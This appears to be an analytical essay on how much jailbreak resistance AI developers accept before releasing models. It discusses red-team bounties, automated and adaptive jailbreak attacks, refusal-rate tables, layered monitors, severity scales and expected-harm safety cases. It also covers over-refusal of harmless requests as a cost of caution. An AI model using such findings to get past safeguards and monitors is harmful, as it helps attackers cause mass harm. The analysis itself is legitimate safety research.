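The results for Astra look better, though different people did the testing. Four private teams attacked it through a special connection that showed them which safeguard had blocked a request. A jailbreak met OpenAI's criteria only if it unlocked behaviour that the policies should block and left the model able to do the relevant tasks. The teams may therefore have found jailbreaks that didn't count because they were too narrow or damaged the model's abilities too much. OpenAI doesn't say how many hours the teams spent.

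OpenAI's automated searches found new ways to get Astra to help with exploit development, and the company added protections against them. The searches had access to Astra's private reasoning and the safety policies, which made jailbreaks easier to find. OpenAI's safety report for Astra lists no safeguard test by the UK institute, which had broken through the protections of GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6.

### How much do 1,000 hours of testing show?

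If testers find universal jailbreaks at a constant average rate of r per hour, the chance that they find none in T hours is

e^(−rT)

If testers find an average of three jailbreaks per 1,000 hours, they still have a 5% chance of finding none when T = 1,000. The Fable 5 bounty therefore can't confidently rule out a rate of about one jailbreak every 330 hours. Ten people with the same skills as the testers could put in 330 hours in less than a week.

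In Anthropic's public test of 2025, participants found one universal jailbreak in about 3,700 hours. At that rate, the chance of finding none in 1,000 hours would be about 76%, so the bounty result alone doesn't show that Fable 5 was harder to jailbreak than the 2025 system. The comparison is also limited because the 2025 system covered a different subject, chemical weapons.

Anthropic's outside testing totaled thousands of hours, which makes a high rate of discovery less likely. One partner tried 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques on harmful cybersecurity requests, and Fable 5 complied with none. Anthropic also built an automated attacker that had 400 turns to get help with a short task and could rewind the conversation after a block. Fable 5 resisted it better than Anthropic's earlier public models, but most of the tasks were simple. Anthropic had seen no successful jailbreaks on more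 complex and realistic tasks.

*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) reports an independent test done soon after the launch. Researchers attacked Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 with four families of automated jailbreaks, using 7,826 harmful requests from ten categories, and had three judge models vote on each apparent success. Both models resisted most of the attacks. Disguising a request in a fixed way almost never worked, and most successes came from attacks that adapted to the model's answers. A test that uses only known disguises can therefore make a model look much safer than it is.

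The skill of the testers matters too, since a few days of testing by specialists may reveal more than a thousand hours by enthusiasts. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, measures how much effort the institute's experts need to jailbreak a model. For some kinds of malicious request, the effort differed 40-fold between two models released six months apart. But the institute found vulnerabilities in every system it tested.

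Xander Davies, a researcher at the institute, describes an increase from 10 minutes to seven hours over six months. Davies's *State of Jailbreaks* (2025) also reports that general ability explains only about 10% of the variation in jailbreak resistance between models. Developers therefore can't assume that a more capable model will be harder to jailbreak, and have to work on safeguards directly.

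Seven hours is a large improvement on 10 minutes, but the cost is still small for a serious criminal. If a specialist charged $300 an hour, finding the jailbreak would cost $2,100, a tiny fraction of the ransoms in the 2025 extortion case.

Whether such a jailbreak is costly enough also depends on how long it keeps working. An attacker may have to start again if the developer detects the jailbreak on the first day and bans the account, but can spread the $2,100 over many attacks if it works unnoticed for a month. Anthropic's aim requires jailbreaks to be both hard to find and short-lived, and the published release tests mainly measure how hard they are to find.

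### Astra's refusal rates by category

OpenAI also tested its models with a fixed set of adversarial prompts. The table shows the share of these prompts that each model refused to help with. GPT-6 Sol is a cheaper model that OpenAI released later in September 2026.

| Type of request | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, high risk | 11.5% | 5.8% | 85.8% | 97.3% |
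| Biology, severe | 12.1% | 10.3% | 81.3% | 98.2% |
| Violence, moderate | 22.3% | 21.6% | 89.5% | 94.7% |
| Violence, severe | 38.0% | 48.3% | 90.5% | 98.3% |
| Cybersecurity | 57.0% | 59.0% | 79.8% | 91.5% |

The improvement from GPT-5.6 Sol to Astra is far too large to be due to chance, but attacker models wrote the prompts to defeat older GPT models, which exaggerates the improvement. Sol's 5.8% therefore doesn't mean it would help ordinary users with 94% of dangerous biology requests.

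Half the test prompts in each category came from an attacker model that OpenAI had not used to produce Astra's training data, so Astra could not have done well on those prompts just by memorising that attacker's methods. Still, a fairer comparison would give attackers the same time to adapt to each model. OpenAI ran a test closer to this, in which attackers responded to the model's answers over several turns. A model passed only if it gave no unsafe help in any of a set number of attempts. Astra did better than earlier models on this test as well.

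OpenAI switched off the production classifiers for all these tests, so the scores cover only one layer of protection. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI separately tested its monitoring system on a difficult set of examples. The system caught 94.8% of high-risk conversations in biology and 80.6% in cybersecurity.

We can use these figures to estimate how much the second layer might matter if we assume that the monitoring system did equally well on the adversarial prompts and that its mistakes were unrelated to the model's. GPT-5.6 Sol failed to refuse 94.2% of the high-risk biology prompts, and the monitor would miss 5.2% of those, so about 4.9% would get past both layers. For cybersecurity, 41% would get past the model and about 8% past both layers. Biology would then be better protected than cybersecurity, even though the model alone did much worse on biology. The real figures could be higher if the two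 layers tend to miss the same prompts.

Cybersecurity is also Astra's weakest category in the table, with 8.5% of the prompts succeeding. OpenAI considers Astra most dangerous in this area and gives it the highest capability rating, Critical. The scores contain no evidence that OpenAI required more resistance from the model itself there, although the prompts in some categories may be harder to resist than those in others.

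GPT-6 Sol refused fewer of the prompts than Astra in every category. OpenAI rates Sol one level lower in cybersecurity and protects it with the safeguards designed for GPT-5.6. OpenAI seems willing to accept weaker jailbreak resistance from a model that can do less damage.

### Anthropic's jailbreak severity scale

A count of jailbreaks gives the same weight to a trivial bypass as to one that would let an amateur attack a power grid. In July 2026, after the dispute over Amazon's discovery, Anthropic published Cyber Jailbreak Severity, a draft scale for rating jailbreaks. Its five levels are 0 (informational), 1 (low), 2 (medium), 3 (high) and 4 (critical), and each is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

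The rating depends on four factors, which Anthropic calls axes.

| Axis | Question | What affects the score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does the jailbreak take attackers beyond the tools they already have? | The top score is for expert-level results, or a large speed-up for experts, with severe consequences |
| Breadth | How many kinds of target or task does it work on? | A technique that works on a single flaw scores 0 |
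| Ease of weaponization | How much work and skill does it take to turn the technique into an attack? | The score rises as the model does more of the work |
| Discoverability | How easily can an attacker get hold of the technique? | A public technique gets the full score |

An assessor adds the four scores to get a provisional level. If the capability gain is zero, the rating stops at level 0 regardless of the other scores. The assessor can raise the provisional level but never lower it. They might raise it if the developer has no quick way to fix the problem, or if the jailbreak, even an unreliable one, exposed a critical new flaw in widely used software.

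Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. If a jailbreak had made a model find the flaw that month, when no other tool could, the capability gain would have been large. If the same jailbreak made a model do the same today, the level would be 0, because every security scanner already detects the flaw.

The bypass that led to Fable 5's suspension would probably be at level 0 on this scale if Anthropic is right that weaker models could do everything the bypass let Fable 5 do. That rating would not have resolved the officials' worry about what else attackers might find, because the scale rates only jailbreaks already found.

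The discoverability score has a related weakness, because a technique can score 0 when a trusted tester has kept it confidential, even if another attacker could find it quickly. The UK institute's GPT-5.5 jailbreak could qualify for a 0, although it took only six hours to develop. Assessors could correct for this by raising the final level, but they would need to estimate how long an outsider would take to find the technique.

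Anthropic offers the scale as a common language for companies and governments, not as a rule for when to release a model. OpenAI is also working with other companies on a shared rating system. A release rule would also have to specify how many jailbreaks of each level a developer may leave unfixed and how long attackers should be expected to take to find another.

### Weaker protection against ordinary harms

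Developers accept much less jailbreak resistance for harms that are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Davies reports that the institute's experts needed about five hours to get help with biological misuse, but about 10 minutes to get other harmful content.

Some of the difference comes from which topics developers' extra safeguards cover. OpenAI's two-stage monitoring system covers biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Anthropic's cybersecurity classifiers for Fable 5 leave out fraud and scams that involve no malware or hacking. Anthropic says that separate classifiers cover some of the excluded topics and that it doesn't consider others harmful.

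For ordinary harms, OpenAI estimates how often a model will break its rules in everyday use. Before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, it had the model write new replies to past ChatGPT conversations. OpenAI predicted that about 86 replies per million would break its harassment policy, and that the share with forbidden sexual content would rise from 0.05% to 0.07%. It concluded that the model still met its safety standard.

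The tests behind these figures included no deliberate attempts to defeat the safeguards, so they don't measure attack success rates. But the figures show that OpenAI accepted a known failure rate, and even a small increase. It released the model although the model's safety score on difficult prompts about gore was 0.708, down from 0.800 for GPT-5.5.

A lower standard makes sense when a single failure does little damage. Someone who wants to write an abusive message doesn't need AI, so a jailbreak helps them little. Fraud is a harder case, because a criminal can use one jailbreak to write thousands of convincing messages. The victims' combined losses could be large, even though no single message would be a catastrophe.

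Developers can strengthen protection outside biology and cybersecurity. Astra, for example, refused 98.3% of the adversarial prompts about severe violence, about the same share as in biology. OpenAI's published jailbreak scores have no category for fraud or abusive text, so we can't tell from them whether the new training helped there too.

### xAI, Meta and Chinese developers

According to the institute's trends report, the strength of safeguards varies between models. The report doesn't set out to compare named developers, so we can't use it to rank xAI or Meta against OpenAI and Anthropic. The scandal over Grok's image tools doesn't show how well Grok would resist an expert asking about biological weapons, because users got the images without a jailbreak.

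The evidence about open-weight models is better. Davies found them about 15 times easier to jailbreak than closed ones. At that ratio, if an expert needed five hours to jailbreak a closed model, an open one would take about 20 minutes. The government tests of Moonshot's Kimi K3 fit this pattern, since the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks.

A developer of open-weight models also can't keep the promise that Anthropic and OpenAI rely on, to find and fix new jailbreaks after launch. People who have downloaded the model can ignore updates, run it without classifiers, and use it without an account that the developer could ban. The jailbreak resistance the developer accepts at release is therefore the most the model will ever have.

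## Does the accepted level follow from a catastrophe threshold?

OpenAI and Anthropic reserve their strictest safeguards for models that could contribute to a catastrophe. In principle, a developer could use a catastrophe threshold to work out how much jailbreak resistance a model needs before release. It would decide how much expected harm is tolerable, then calculate how many successful jailbreaks would cause that much. Most published thresholds include neither step. They describe what a dangerous model can do, and the developer then judges whether its safeguards are good enough.

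### Thresholds without a tolerable risk

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two capability levels, High and Critical. In biology, a model is High if it gives people with basic technical training meaningfully more help in creating a known biological or chemical threat than the tools available in 2021. It is Critical if it could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or could use laboratory equipment to make a biological threat without human help. The framework is meant to prevent "severe harm", by which OpenAI means harm that kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or that causes economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars.

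OpenAI promises not to release a High model until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. For a Critical model, it also requires such safeguards during development. It doesn't say what annual chance of severe harm would be low enough, or what jailbreak rate would be too high. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that this standard "sounds necessary and sufficient for any dangerous capability level", so it tells us little about what OpenAI will do at any level.

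OpenAI described GPT-6 Astra's abilities much more specifically than the safeguards they required. It reported that the model had built a working attack that ran commands on the computer when a hardened browser opened a file, which helped establish that Astra was Critical in cybersecurity. OpenAI then judged that the safeguards sufficiently minimized the risk, but it didn't say whether a refusal rate of 85% in its cybersecurity jailbreak tests, instead of 91.5%, would have been too low.

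The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July also starts from capabilities. One threshold covers models that could significantly help people with an undergraduate science background make and use chemical or biological weapons. Another covers models that could replace the rare specialists a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon with consequences at least as bad as those of COVID-19. For the first threshold, Anthropic recommends that developers make "a strong argument" that their products won't make individuals and small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, but it doesn't quantify "significantly". None of the policy's four thresholds specifically covers cyberattacks, which were the subject of the jailbreak that led to Fable 5 being taken off the market.

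Anthropic promises in its policy that the weapons classifiers for its own models will be at least as resistant to jailbreaks as its initial Constitutional Classifiers. But this minimum comes from an earlier system's performance, and the policy doesn't connect it to any level of expected harm.

California's SB 53, as quoted in xAI (2025), defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion of damage. A cyberattack counts only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight, so the definition seems to exclude attacks in which a criminal jailbreaks a model and directs each step. The thresholds also set a minimum size for a catastrophe but no acceptable probability of one.

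The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI comes closer to requiring such a figure. Developers that follow it set criteria for acceptable risk, add a safety margin and decide whether each model meets the criteria. METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, used the Code to write a template in which this decision is a separate step after identifying and analysing the risks. But the developers choose the criteria themselves and can express them as levels of capability.

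OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet the Code and California's law, sets three risk tiers each for cyberattacks, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and for loss of control of a model. It sets none for harmful manipulation, where OpenAI calls its approach "exploratory". OpenAI estimates the probability and severity of harm in biology and cybersecurity, and won't release a model if the remaining risk exceeds "acceptable levels", which it doesn't publish. It has to record why it considers the risk acceptable and what could change that conclusion.

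xAI gave the clearest figure. In December 2025, it required a model to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions in an internal set on biology and chemistry before release. xAI didn't explain how it derived the figure or say whether the questions included jailbreaks. By June 2026, xAI (2026) had replaced the figure with a general promise to keep risks "acceptable".

| Policy | Harm it covers | Standard for release | Numerical limit |
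|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars | Safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk | None |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Includes incidents with over 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage | Remaining risk within "acceptable levels" | None |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | The most severe harms, such as threats to human survival | "Strong argument" recommended to all developers | None |
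| xAI, December 2025 | Includes incidents with over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage | Few restricted questions answered | Under 1 in 20 |
| xAI, June 2026 | Severe or systemic harm | Risk "acceptable", with a safety margin | None |

These thresholds still help to explain which models and subjects get stricter safeguards against jailbreaks, but not how strict the safeguards are. OpenAI gave Astra stronger protection than GPT-6 Sol, which it rates lower in cybersecurity. Anthropic's policy for new biological weapons is to extend its protections to more kinds of use, and it blocked far more biology requests at Fable 5's launch than it had for earlier models.

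### From red-team effort to expected harm

Aviation regulators start from a numerical limit on catastrophic failures. Designers of large airliners have to show that a failure that would destroy the aircraft should happen less than about once in a billion flight hours, and they can then work out how reliable each part needs to be. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) proposes something similar for jailbreaks. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In the paper's example, a hypothetical developer argues that misuse of its AI assistant adds less than a fixed amount of expected harm, such as a number of deaths per year.

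The argument covers novices, meaning people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000. An attempt counts if the person spends more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm. Experts write a set of requests that such a person would want a model to answer. A paid red team then tries to get around the safeguards and obtain answers. The developer records how many requests each red-team member has gotten the model to answer after a given amount of time, and scores each answer by how helpful it is compared with what the model would give without safeguards.

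Account bans would keep interrupting this test, so the developer measures them separately. It tells testers when they would have been banned and adds the time a real user would need to get a new account. It then estimates how long it takes to get any given number of requests past the safeguards.

The next step is to estimate whether attackers would spend that long. Expected harm per year is

a × D × P

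where a is the number of attempts, D the damage from a success and P the average chance that an attempt succeeds. P depends on how long people are willing to keep trying and on their chance of success after that much time. The developer calculates the harm with no AI assistant, with an unprotected one and with the safeguards in place. The harm that the protected assistant adds is the third figure minus the first.

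In this model, safeguards reduce risk by wasting the attacker's time. As an invented example, suppose 20 novices a year try to make a biological weapon. With an unprotected model, each has a 5% chance of success after three months of work and none before that. If 30% of them are willing to spend three months, the expected number of successes is

20 × 0.30 × 0.05 = 0.3 per year

Now suppose that getting around the safeguards takes another four months, and that only 5% of the novices would spend seven months in total. The expected number of successes falls to 0.05 a year. If it would have been 0.02 without any AI assistant, the safeguards cut the added risk from 0.28 successes a year to 0.03.

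The size of the delay is therefore crucial. The UK AI Security Institute's experts needed about five hours to find a jailbreak that gave them help with biological misuse, which would add less than a day to a three-month project. If novices could find such a jailbreak as quickly, the delay would deter hardly anyone in the example. Most novices would be slower, and they could have to start again if the developer banned them or fixed the jailbreak. To estimate the risk, a developer would have to measure these delays as well as the time an expert needs to find the first jailbreak.

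The developer also has to keep testing after release, because many more people will then be looking for jailbreaks. Clymer and colleagues assume that the developer can fix the safeguards or restrict access within a month of seeing the risk rise towards the limit. When they simulated a universal jailbreak that suddenly made all the safeguards useless, using illustrative inputs, the risk took three months to exceed the limit because attackers still had a lot of work to do. A month would be much too slow if a few answers were enough to cause the harm within days, and they do not solve that problem.

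They call their calculation "a toy model with highly uncertain parameters". The red team can measure how long the safeguards take to defeat, provided its members are skilled and have no financial interest in the model's release. Experts estimate the number of attempts, the attackers' persistence and the damage from a success. Nobody has good data on how long would-be bioterrorists persist. In the example above, if 10% rather than 5% of the novices would spend seven months, the added risk would be 0.08 successes a year rather than 0.03.

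A developer can choose pessimistic values to avoid underestimating the risk. But Clymer and colleagues warn that if the values are too pessimistic, the developer will be "crying wolf" and might refuse many harmless requests to prevent unlikely attacks.

Some of the model's simplifications could also understate the risk. The model assumes that a public jailbreak doesn't encourage more people to try, and that an assistant helps attackers only by saving time. It also covers only novices, although Anthropic's broad biology block for Fable 5 was partly a response to well-resourced groups.

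### What jailbreak rate would a limit on deaths allow?

A simpler invented example shows how to get from a limit on deaths to a jailbreak rate. Suppose that 100 serious actors a year try to cause mass death, that unblocked help from a model adds 1 percentage point to each one's chance of success, and that a success kills 100,000 people. Without safeguards, the model adds

100 × 0.01 × 100,000 = 100,000 expected deaths per year

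If the limit is 1,000, the safeguards can let only 1% of the actors through. Suppose each actor can make 100 independent attempts and needs only one to succeed. The pass rate for each attempt, p, must then satisfy

1 − (1 − p)¹⁰⁰ ≤ 0.01

which gives a p of about 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000.

| Attempts that succeed | Actors who get through | Added expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 99.4% | 99,400 |
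| 1% | 63.4% | 63,400 |
| 0.1% | 9.5% | 9,500 |
| 0.01% | 1.0% | 1,000 |

In this example, a safeguard that stops 99% of attempts would still let most of the actors through. As a rough comparison, Astra on its own failed to refuse 2.7% of high-risk biology prompts in OpenAI's jailbreak tests. If its monitoring system missed 5.2% of those, as GPT-5.6's did in a separate test, about 0.14% would get past both layers, which is 14 times the rate the example allows. This doesn't show that Astra is too dangerous, because the example's inputs are invented, bans could stop an actor long before the hundredth attempt, and making a weapon would take many answers.

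The expected deaths also depend heavily on the assumption that attempts are independent. Suppose instead that 1% of the actors have a method that always works and the others never succeed. The success rate per attempt is still 1%, but only 1% of the actors get through, and the expected deaths fall from 63,400 to 1,000. A developer that knows only the attack success rate can't tell which situation it is in.

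If a universal jailbreak becomes public, by contrast, all 100 actors can use it. If the harm built up evenly over the year, less than four days of unrestricted access would be enough to reach the limit of 1,000 deaths. Developers had more time in the simulation by Clymer and colleagues because it included the time needed to prepare an attack.

Changing the other inputs can move the answer even further. With 10 actors and an added chance of 0.1 percentage points each, the model would add 1,000 expected deaths even if every jailbreak worked, which would meet the limit. With the original 100 actors and 1 percentage point, but 10 million deaths per success, the pass rate would have to be about one in a million.

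Setting the limit is a political and moral choice about how many expected deaths to accept in exchange for the medical research and other benefits that stricter safeguards would block. A profit-seeking developer weighs its own losses from refusals against those from jailbreaks, so the rate it chooses would match such a limit only by coincidence.

### Forecasts of biological risk

Experts have estimated some of the missing numbers. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 study, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 people with strong forecasting records estimated the chance that humans would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. They then revised their forecasts for different assumptions about AI. The table gives the median expert's answers.

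| Assumption | Chance of an epidemic in the year |
|---|---|
| No special assumption | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists at troubleshooting experiments | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with protection against jailbreaks and screening of DNA orders | 0.4% |

The measures in the last row remove about nine tenths of the increase from AI, but we can't attribute all of that to jailbreak resistance. The experts also assumed that the law would ban open-weight releases of the most advanced models and require companies that make DNA to screen customers and orders. Screening could stop an attacker who had jailbroken a model, or one who had never used AI. The jailbreak rate that a developer can safely accept therefore depends partly on how well those companies screen.

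The example with 100 actors is far more pessimistic than these forecasts. It implies one extra successful attack per year, while the experts thought that AI able to help half of non-experts make influenza virus would add about one epidemic per century. If such an epidemic killed a million people on average, a rise of 0.95 percentage points in its annual probability would mean 9,500 added deaths per year. A limit of 1,000 added deaths per year would then allow about 10% of the actors to get through, or a pass rate of about 0.11% per attempt. If the average epidemic killed only 100,000 people, the added deaths would be below the limit without any safeguards.

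Most of the experts expected AI to match a top team of virologists on the troubleshooting test only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. If the experts were right about the consequences of AI reaching that level, the risk had already risen to about 1.5% a year when the institute published their answers.

Later evidence moved the forecasts in the other direction. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, most forecasters slightly lowered their estimates of a large outbreak in 2028 after seeing the results of a randomised trial of how much language models help people with laboratory work. They also predicted that if a future trial found a fivefold improvement from AI, the chance of an outbreak would only double. This may be because an attacker needs more than laboratory skill. A developer that measures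 how much its model helps in the laboratory therefore can't assume that the risk of a catastrophe will rise by the same factor.

### When a rival sets the baseline

The amount of harm a model adds depends on what we compare it with. For its High threshold in biology, OpenAI compares the model with the tools of 2021. For new biological weapons, Anthropic suggests comparing it with the best AI models of 2023. When Anthropic introduced stronger weapons safeguards for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it wanted to block extended help that was "additive to what is already possible without large language models". Because these baselines are fixed, a rival's new release can't make a model look safer by comparison.

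In cybersecurity, Anthropic instead uses a baseline that changes with what other tools can do, both in its rule on finding software flaws and in its jailbreak severity scale.

Suppose 100 attackers each have a 1% chance of success with the tools of 2021, 1.8% with a rival's unprotected model and 2% with a developer's new model. Each success would kill 100,000 people, and the limit is 1,000 expected deaths. Compared with the 2021 tools, the new model adds 1 percentage point to each attacker's chance, so its safeguards can let 1% of attackers through. Compared with the rival's model, it adds 0.2 points, so they can let 5% through. If the rival's model also gave attackers a 2% chance, the new model would add nothing and its developer could justify having no safeguards.

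The rival with the weakest safeguards can therefore set the jailbreak rate for everyone, if its model is nearly as capable. A developer also benefits commercially from finding that other models can do the same things, because it can then refuse fewer harmless requests. That makes independent comparisons valuable, especially when the developer uses them to justify looser safeguards.

OpenAI's framework explicitly allows for competitors' releases. According to Fortune (2025), the company would consider releasing a model with critical risk if a rival had already released a similar one. The Decoder reports that OpenAI may adjust its requirements when another company releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, provided the overall level of risk doesn't increase. This condition may be easy to meet, because once attackers can freely use the rival's model, a second unprotected model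 of the same quality may add very little risk. OpenAI relied on Astra's own safeguards, not this argument, when it announced that the model was safe enough to release.

### Anthropic's change of policy in February 2026

Anthropic originally promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next capability level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. It dropped that promise in February 2026. One executive told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", Semafor reports.

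Anthropic's current policy presents this as a collective action problem. Anthropic argues that if one careful company stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. The company now separates its own plans, which it intends to follow regardless of what competitors do, from its recommendations for the whole industry. It says it "cannot commit" to following those recommendations if other developers don't.

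The change didn't immediately weaken safeguards against jailbreaks. Anthropic kept its minimum standard for weapons classifiers, and less than four months later it launched Fable 5 with its strictest limits so far. Anthropic (2026) also clarified in April that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit. But the company no longer promises to hold back a release if protections are inadequate, so outsiders have to rely more on its judgement.

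When Anthropic justifies going ahead partly by pointing to risks from other developers, its rules require it to publish what it knows about their models and safeguards, explain how the comparison affected its decision, and describe what it did to encourage regulation. If the comparison plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the risk report. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if it adds little to the risk from everyone else's models. These rules make it harder to loosen safeguards quietly, but they don't limit the total risk.

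Competitors can also raise Anthropic's standards. If a rival has a clearly better protection that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay a model. For models that can automate AI research, it does promise a delay under one condition. If all competitors with such models can make strong arguments that catastrophic risk is contained, Anthropic will delay its own model until it matches their overall level of protection.

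### Should only added risk count?

The case for counting only added risk is strongest when an equally capable model has no safeguards. Suppose four of five equally capable models would each let 1% of the 100 actors through, and the fifth would let everyone through. The four careful developers refuse many harmless requests but save nobody, because an attacker can use the fifth model. They could loosen their safeguards without increasing expected deaths, and their honest customers would benefit.

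In practice, the alternatives are often less capable, as Kimi K3 was at cyberattacks, so a closed developer still has reason to refuse tasks that those models can't do. It has to compare models task by task, because two with similar overall scores may differ greatly on the task an attacker needs.

The main objection is that small additions to risk accumulate. If the fifth developer adopts the same safeguards as the others and the five fail independently, about 4.9% of the actors will get through at least one model. That means 4,900 expected deaths, although each developer on its own meets the limit of 1,000. To keep the total at 1,000, each could let through only about 0.2% of the actors.

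Risk can also build up over time. Suppose an attacker starts with a 1% chance of success, and each new model raises that chance by a tenth of its current value. Each increase looks small, but after 24 releases the chance is almost 10%. A developer that compares its model only with the previous one would miss this nearly tenfold increase, while comparing it with a fixed baseline, such as the tools of 2021, would reveal it.

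If two companies release equally capable models without safeguards on the same day, each can truthfully argue that withdrawing its own model would save nobody, because the other model would remain available. In the example, the two models together would add 100,000 expected deaths per year. The companies would have to act together to prevent these deaths, which is why Anthropic presents the problem as one for the whole industry.

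Someone would have to divide an industry-wide limit between developers and check that they kept to it. Anthropic recommends that third parties decide which developers have to make a case for the safety of their models, and whether each case is good enough. It also wants countries to coordinate their standards of evidence to avoid a race to the bottom. Under such a system, a developer couldn't justify a weak safeguard just by showing that a competitor's was weaker.
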